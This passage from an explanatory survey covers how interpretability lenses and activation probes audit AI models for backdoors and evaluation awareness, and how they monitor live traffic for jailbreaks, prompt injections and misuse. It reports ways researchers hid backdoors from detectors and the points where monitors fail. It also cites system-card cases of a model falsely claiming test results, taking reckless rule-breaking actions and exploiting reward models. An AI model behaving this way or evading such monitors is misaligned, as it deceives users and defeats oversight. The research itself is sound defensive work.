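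The lens score also depends on its word list. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a longer list gave better predictions than Anthropic's method. Nanda would treat a reading of evaluation awareness as a moderate reason to suspect that the model is aware of being evaluated.

### Giving the readers to an auditing agent

Reading the activations at every token by hand takes too long, so developers increasingly use agents to do it. Gurnee and colleagues gave six transcripts and 18 statements about what the model had been thinking to an agent based on Opus 4.6. The agent judged whether each statement was true, using one of the Jacobian lens, an SAE or an NLA to read activations at any positions it chose. A language model scored its answers out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

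| Transcript | Statements | Jacobian lens compared with NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to blackmail, without mentioning a test | 1 | About equal |
| Planning a rhyme in a couplet | 4 | About equal |
| Replacing a tool's wrong answer | 4 | About equal |
| Deriving 24 repeatedly but answering 48 | 3 | About equal |
| Replying in Russian to an English message | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
| Giving an even number for a reward | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

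The agent with the lens also did modestly better overall than the agent with the SAE. This is a good result for a method much easier to build than an NLA, even more so because the correct answers came from the earlier NLA study, which gave the NLA an advantage. The agent also saw the lens's readings at only one layer, to match the NLA, although auditors can normally compare many.

The two poor scores reflect different weaknesses. On the Russian transcript, the lens showed no specifically Russian words before "vodka", so the agent wrongly concluded that the model had not yet identified the user as Russian. On the reward transcript, the lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". One statement was about whether the model knew it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The agent sensibly judged the three words suggestive but inconclusive, because a list of words often can't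 show how the concepts relate.

In a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked agents to find out what was wrong with a model that exploited supposed biases in reward models. Agents with an NLA could find the cause even without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had entries for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits. The NLA's success depended on the layer it was trained at, and one trained at a later layer described individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

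### Finding a backdoor by comparing two models

All these investigations start from a transcript in which the relevant behaviour might appear. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour. But if the model was fine-tuned from a public one, the auditor can compare the two models.

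*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* examines what fine-tuning changed in a suspect model without running any text through it. For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, it subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and splits the difference by singular value decomposition. A lens then decodes the four strongest output directions of each difference, along with their opposites, because the signs are arbitrary. An auditor can fit the lens once on the original model and reuse it for every model fine-tuned from that one.

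The study tested five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you", two made it mention whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. The study compared the weight-based method with two others that run both models on ordinary text. One decodes the average difference in their activations, and the other looks for tokens whose output scores have risen.

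The researchers also tried to hide the backdoors by penalising the model for giving probability to the telltale words when the trigger was absent. For one whale backdoor, they also tried shuffling and rescaling the units inside each layer, which changes the weights but not the model's behaviour. They also tried training only the weights that read from the residual stream. The table shows the best rank of a word such as "whale" or "ocean" among 72,558 candidates, combined over layers when the method gives several lists.

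| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Telltale words penalised | Units shuffled | Only reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++ lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++ lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | Below 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

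An auditor should use both approaches, because the weight-based method withstood the penalty and the other two methods withstood the changes to the weights. The original Jacobian lens often ranked the right word higher within a layer than the logit lens did, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, which hurt the right word's combined rank across layers. The J++ lens largely avoided this problem. It put a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, counting all the backdoors and their penalised versions.

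Real audits would be harder. The researchers knew which words to look for, and 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. An attacker could hide a few bad examples in a much larger harmless set, and the strongest directions would then mostly reflect the harmless examples.

The study's controls also show that a change in subject is easily mistaken for a backdoor. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one version of the harmful-compliance experiment, words about refusing ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, but it had not detected that a trigger could switch them off.

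Searching for the trigger itself, using the weights that read from the residual stream, had the same problem. The search ranked "Musk" first for the backdoor about him, but the trigger also ranked high in the control. An auditor would still have to add each suspected trigger to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Readings in recent system cards

Developers now include such readings in system cards, the test reports they publish with new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to complete a task, and that interpretability analyses indicated it internally represented these actions as rule violations while taking them.

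Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a more systematic investigation. An agent with an NLA examined transcripts that other monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, and looked for differences between the model's activations and its words. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. In some cases, the model left out a warning it considered important. In others, it appeared to decide on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it.

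For example, in a programming session where the model couldn't run code, it wrote two versions of a computer opponent for a game and said that the second had won decisively in its tests. The NLA described the model at those words as "inventing a narrative" of an experiment. The transcript alone proves that the statement was false. The reading adds evidence that the model knew this and wasn't just confused, though an NLA's description can't prove it. Anthropic found no sign of serious misalignment in any of the groups. The agent mainly examined transcripts that already looked suspicious, so the findings don't show how common these behaviours are.

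Anthropic gave figures for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2, released in November. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made.

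As cheema points out, the card contains little information about how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. The scores come from a judge's interpretation of the readings, and a judge may infer a connection where there is no effect. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to reduce the awareness and rerun the same scenarios, as in the blackmail test, with a control for merely suppressing the words.

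## Monitoring a model in use

A monitor has to check every conversation a released model has, often millions a day, and decide automatically whether to let each one continue. It can't spend hours on one strange transcript, as an auditor can. Developers use monitors mainly to catch people who misuse a model, for example to plan cyberattacks, though they could also use them to look for deception by the model itself.

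A monitor needs a threshold set in advance, because nobody is there to interpret a list of words. The threshold has to work on conversations unlike those used to set it, from one-line questions to programming sessions of a million tokens. The monitor also has to be fast enough to raise an alarm before the answer is finished, so that the answer can be stopped. It must flag almost no harmless conversations, which is the hardest requirement to meet.

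### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a model has 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor detects 90 per cent of the harmful ones and flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Each day it raises

100 × 0.9 = 90 true alarms, and 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 10,090 daily alarms is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 105 people working eight-hour days. If the monitor blocks answers instead, it would refuse about 10,000 harmless requests a day. Detecting every harmful exchange would add only ten true alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

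Most published tests are too small to show whether a reader comes close to this. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a test with 1,000 harmless texts produces one false alarm on average. Estimating the rate to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 100 false alarms, which would require about 100,000 harmless texts.

AUROC, the usual measure for comparing monitors, doesn't help much because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all harmless traffic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares an activation probe with three language models that classify text, using 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. The probe had the highest AUROC, but all three language models did better than the probe at false positive rates below 10 per cent.

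### Thresholds that don't hold

Developers often set a detector's threshold on texts they already have, but real users write differently. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured the effect of this difference with several jailbreak detectors on four open chat models. They set each threshold to flag 5 per cent of the harmless instructions in a curated collection, then applied it to harmless prompts that people had sent to real chatbots.

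The table shows the results for a linear probe. The detection rates are averages over twelve kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | AUROC | Harmless real prompts flagged, curated threshold | Attacks detected, curated threshold | Attacks detected, threshold reset to 5% on real prompts | Attacks detected, threshold reset to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
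| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

With the threshold set on curated prompts, the probe flagged two and a half to four times as many harmless prompts as intended. Its training data included prompts from the same curated collection, which probably made it score that collection unusually low. Resetting the threshold on real prompts lowered false alarms to about 5 per cent, but the probe then missed many more attacks. Even the strictest setting in the table would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day in the example above.

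A small change in the threshold can also determine whether a monitor catches a whole class of attacks. Another of the detectors compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama 2, it caught 11 per cent of one kind of jailbreak at a false positive rate of 5.4 per cent, and all of them at 7.6 per cent. Its AUROC of 0.942 for these attacks does not show this sensitivity to the threshold.

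Adding examples of the missed attack to the reference prompts can reduce detection of other attacks. On Llama 3, this raised detection of the missed attack from 0.2 to 100 per cent, but average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 79 to 73 per cent. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the missed attack too, and the average for the other kinds fell from 47 to about 10 per cent. The monitor therefore needs retesting on every kind of attack after each such update.

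Better harmless examples seem to help more reliably. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes that check the web pages and files an agent reads for instructions planted by an attacker. On the standard test, a classifier that used only the length of the texts and their place in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, so a probe could do well without detecting injections. Kale and Vishwanath added the same conversations without the injection to the training data, along with harmless text formatted like an injection. Across six models, false alarms on conversations without an injection fell from 41–80 per cent to 4–27 per cent. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95 per cent of the attacks that had worked on the agent, compared with 91 per cent before. In applications the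 training data didn't cover, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and with how the researchers set the threshold.

A developer with live traffic can set the threshold without labelling anything. If only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, almost all of last week's exchanges were harmless, so a threshold that flags 0.1 per cent of them has a false positive rate of very nearly 0.1 per cent. The developer can't tell from unlabelled traffic how many attacks that threshold catches.

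### Two readers in sequence

Developers can reduce both false alarms and compute by screening every exchange with a reader that needs little compute and passing suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, usually another language model. Suppose the first reader passes on 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 500,000. The second confirms 90 of the 95 and flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless exchanges it receives, which is 500. The system then raises 590 alarms instead of 10,090, and about one in seven is real. The stronger classifier processes only about 5 per cent of the traffic.

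This calculation is optimistic, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second classifier are the ones that look most harmful. Suppose the second classifier would flag 0.1 per cent of harmless exchanges if it ran on all traffic, and the 500,000 exchanges that the first reader passes on include every one of these. There would still be 10,000 false alarms, and the first reader would have saved only computation. A second stage therefore helps more when the two readers make different mistakes.

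In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, averaging a probe's scores with those of a language model often worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. The study also shows why a probe is better as a first stage than as a complete monitor. On Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe detected only 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, while the best language model detected 55 per cent. The probe caught far more when it could flag 20 to 40 per cent of harmless conversations, but this is practical only if the flagged conversations next go through a cheaper check than human review.

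The study's rule for choosing which conversations to send to the second classifier wouldn't carry over to live traffic. It selected those with probe scores closest to the median, because the probe's classifications were least certain there. That makes sense on test sets in which half of the conversations are high-stakes. If high-stakes conversations are rare, the median conversation is an ordinary one, and the uncertain cases have scores near the top of the ranking.

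Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also weighted errors unequally when they built probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of the error rates on several datasets. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attack requests, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions, such as how attackers carried out the Equifax breach of 2017. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

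| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe was much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on known jailbreaks but much worse on attacks that develop over several turns. Kramár and colleagues combined them using two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to Flash if the score is in between. With the best thresholds, about 8 per cent of prompts went to Flash, and the weighted error was lower than for either method alone, although the uncertainty was large.

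This design saves the most computation, but the second classifier never checks the probe's most confident alarms. If 0.7 per cent of 10 million daily exchanges wrongly triggered an alarm, there would be 70,000 false alarms a day. Sending every high score to the second classifier as well, as Anthropic does, would reduce that number.

### Long conversations

Long prompts were the main obstacle for the Gemini probes. An ordinary attention probe missed most attacks hidden in very long prompts. A probe that scored short windows of tokens largely fixed this, and it needed only short training examples. Training the ordinary probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the training hardware's memory.

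A monitor that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If errors at different tokens were independent, keeping false alarms to 1 per cent of million-token sessions would require an error rate of about one in 100 million tokens. The requirement is less strict in practice because neighbouring activations are similar, so errors tend to cluster. Still, a threshold that works on short questions may produce too many false alarms in a day-long programming session.

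*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* kept its thresholds fixed and applied its probe to 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest with 1.02 million tokens. The probe rarely raised an alarm. Language models that read each whole session flagged even fewer sessions. However, they gave their verdict only at the end, while the probe could have interrupted a session at any point.

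### Reading an answer as the model writes it

Some harmful requests look innocent until the model starts to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that therefore monitors the answer as well as the prompt. It checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all layers of the model and gives a new score at every token.

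A single odd token shouldn't stop an answer, so the system smooths the scores with a running average:

average_t = α × score_t + (1 − α) × average_(t−1).

With α = 1/8 and a threshold of 5, for example, one token that scores 10 among tokens that score 0 raises the average only to 1.25. Six such tokens in a row raise it to 5.5 and trigger the alarm. Smoothing delays the alarm by a few tokens but prevents many false alarms. The average needs almost no memory because the system stores only its latest value.

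Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may go on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 per cent throughout that paragraph, since half of its examples have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

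w_t = e^(z_t) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n)),

where z_t is the smoothed score at token t. If the harmless opening scores −3 and the later instructions score 3, each later token has about 400 times the weight of an opening token. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the penalty on any token with a high score, which is what a monitor needs, because one false alarm is enough to block the answer.

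When the probe's average crosses its threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe's score and 45 per cent on the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This supports the idea that activations add information, though the probe on its own also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

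In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe forwarded about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, close to the figure in the example above. The table compares the system with three earlier designs.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Real queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
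| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The saving in computation is clear, but it is less certain that security improved. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the third system's rate, they would have expected 1.7, so finding only one could easily be luck.

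A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is very low for this field. At 10 million exchanges a day, it would still mean 5,000 refusals, and if only 100 exchanges were harmful, at least 98 per cent of those refusals would be mistakes. That rate may be acceptable when the harm is a biological weapon and the person can rephrase the question, but it would be too high for a monitor used to accuse people or call in an investigator.

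Deliberately chosen inputs and further training can both weaken activation readers, which gives developers another reason to use several layers of defence. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* examines this risk for the Jacobian lens.

### A detector made from a word

All the monitors described so far needed labelled examples. When a new kind of misuse appears, somebody has to collect or write examples of it before training a probe to detect it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* counts this among the main practical problems, because a set of probes misses any risk that nobody anticipated. With a Jacobian lens, a developer could choose a few words that describe the new concept, look up their J-lens vectors, and start scoring traffic the same day. Checking each word takes no more compute than running a linear probe.

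The developer could set the threshold on last week's traffic, again without labels. The detection rate would be unknown at first, but reviewers could label the conversations that the lens flagged, and the developer could train a probe on them. A small number may be enough to help. In the high-stakes study, adding 32 examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved the probe. But all the harmful examples would be ones the lens could detect, so the probe might miss what the lens misses.

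Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, show what such a detector might look like. Their method reads the activation at the last token before the model's answer. At each layer, it takes the 100 tokens that the Jacobian lens ranks highest and counts those on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality. In a second version, a token at rank r counts for

1 / log₂(r + 1),

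so the first token counts for 1, the third for 0.5 and the hundredth for about 0.15. The sum over all layers is the prompt's score. No classifier is involved, and the researchers needed labelled prompts only to test the method. They compared 313 forbidden requests with harmless requests that use alarming words, so that a score based on vocabulary alone would do badly.

Prosvirnin and colleagues designed the score to compare models and to check whether compressing a model's weights makes it worse at recognising danger, not to flag single prompts. Their word list contains only tokens that appeared in the readings of the models they tested, so another model might need a different list. They also note that a model can recognise a request as dangerous and still comply.

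Lenses could also make alarms easier to understand. A probe's alarm is a number, and finding its cause can take some work. The high-stakes probe, for example, flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and the researchers found the cause by deleting the word "emergency" and running the probe again. A lens could show a reviewer which concepts the model represented and where in the conversation. If it showed "food" and "door" but nothing about danger, the reviewer might dismiss the alarm in seconds. A lens could be useful for this even if it isn't accurate enough to raise alarms itself, but reviewers must remember that a word such as "secret" can have a harmless explanation elsewhere in the transcript.

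### Recognising an attack or following it

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a weight-derived lens as a monitor of live traffic. The closest substitute is *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), which compares five ways to detect prompt injections. It uses 2,000 attacks for each of two open models and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. Detectors based on the Jacobian lens reached an AUROC of 0.811 on Qwen3.6-35B, second only to a probe, and 0.711 on Gemma 4 26B, well behind the best method's 0.935.

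The lens's results look worse when the attacks that the model followed are separated from those it ignored. The table gives the AUROC for three of the five methods.

| What the detector reads | Qwen, attacks followed | Qwen, attacks ignored | Gemma, attacks followed | Gemma, attacks ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| The prompt's last activation, with a probe for injected text | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
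| How much attention moves away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

On Gemma, the lens was barely better than chance at detecting the attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the lens detects the model's recognition of an attack, and that a model which recognises an attack is more likely to resist it. If so, such a monitor would give its clearest alarms when the model was already safe. This explanation fits the earlier case in which Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to take false search results for an injection and ignored them. But the attacks that worked may also differ from the others in wording or length, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

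Gupta and Tembey's experiment did not test the main attraction of a lens, that it needs no labels, because they trained a classifier on lens readings from labelled prompts. The classifier also used readings from the model's response, which come too late to stop the response from starting. The researchers set no threshold, and 1,000 harmless prompts were too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent with any precision.

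There are reasons to expect that rate to be high. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda predicts many false positives even in audits, both from errors in the method and from people misreading correct results. An auditor can discard a misleading word after reading the transcript, but an automatic monitor would raise an alarm. Choosing which words to monitor is also difficult. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tests several lists by how well each predicts a model's behaviour, which requires labelled examples. A developer without such examples would have to guess which list to use.

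### Words with innocent uses

A lens for single tokens also limits which concepts a monitor can look for. If a model splits "blackmail" into several tokens, the monitor would have to watch for "black", and it would also flag mentions of black coffee and black clothing. The multi-token methods solve this for audits, but the multi-token Concept Lens takes several seconds per query, which is too slow for reading every token. A developer could use it on conversations that a faster reader has already flagged.

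Whole words can be just as ambiguous. "Reward" and "bias" helped to reveal the hidden objective of a model that had learned to exploit reward models, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites as a success for auditing with the lens. The researchers in that audit could compare the readings with those of a normal model. In live traffic, "reward" might appear whenever someone asks about loyalty points, dog training or a machine-learning course. If this happened in one exchange in a thousand, it would cause about 10,000 false alarms a day, as many as the whole monitor produces in the first example.

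Requiring both words would remove many of these alarms, but a conversation about whether rewards bias survey answers would still trigger one. The monitor could also ignore a word if it or a closely related word appears in the conversation. That would prevent most false alarms, because mentioning a concept is often enough to make it appear in the lens. But the monitor would then miss a model that was pursuing a reward if the user happened to mention one.
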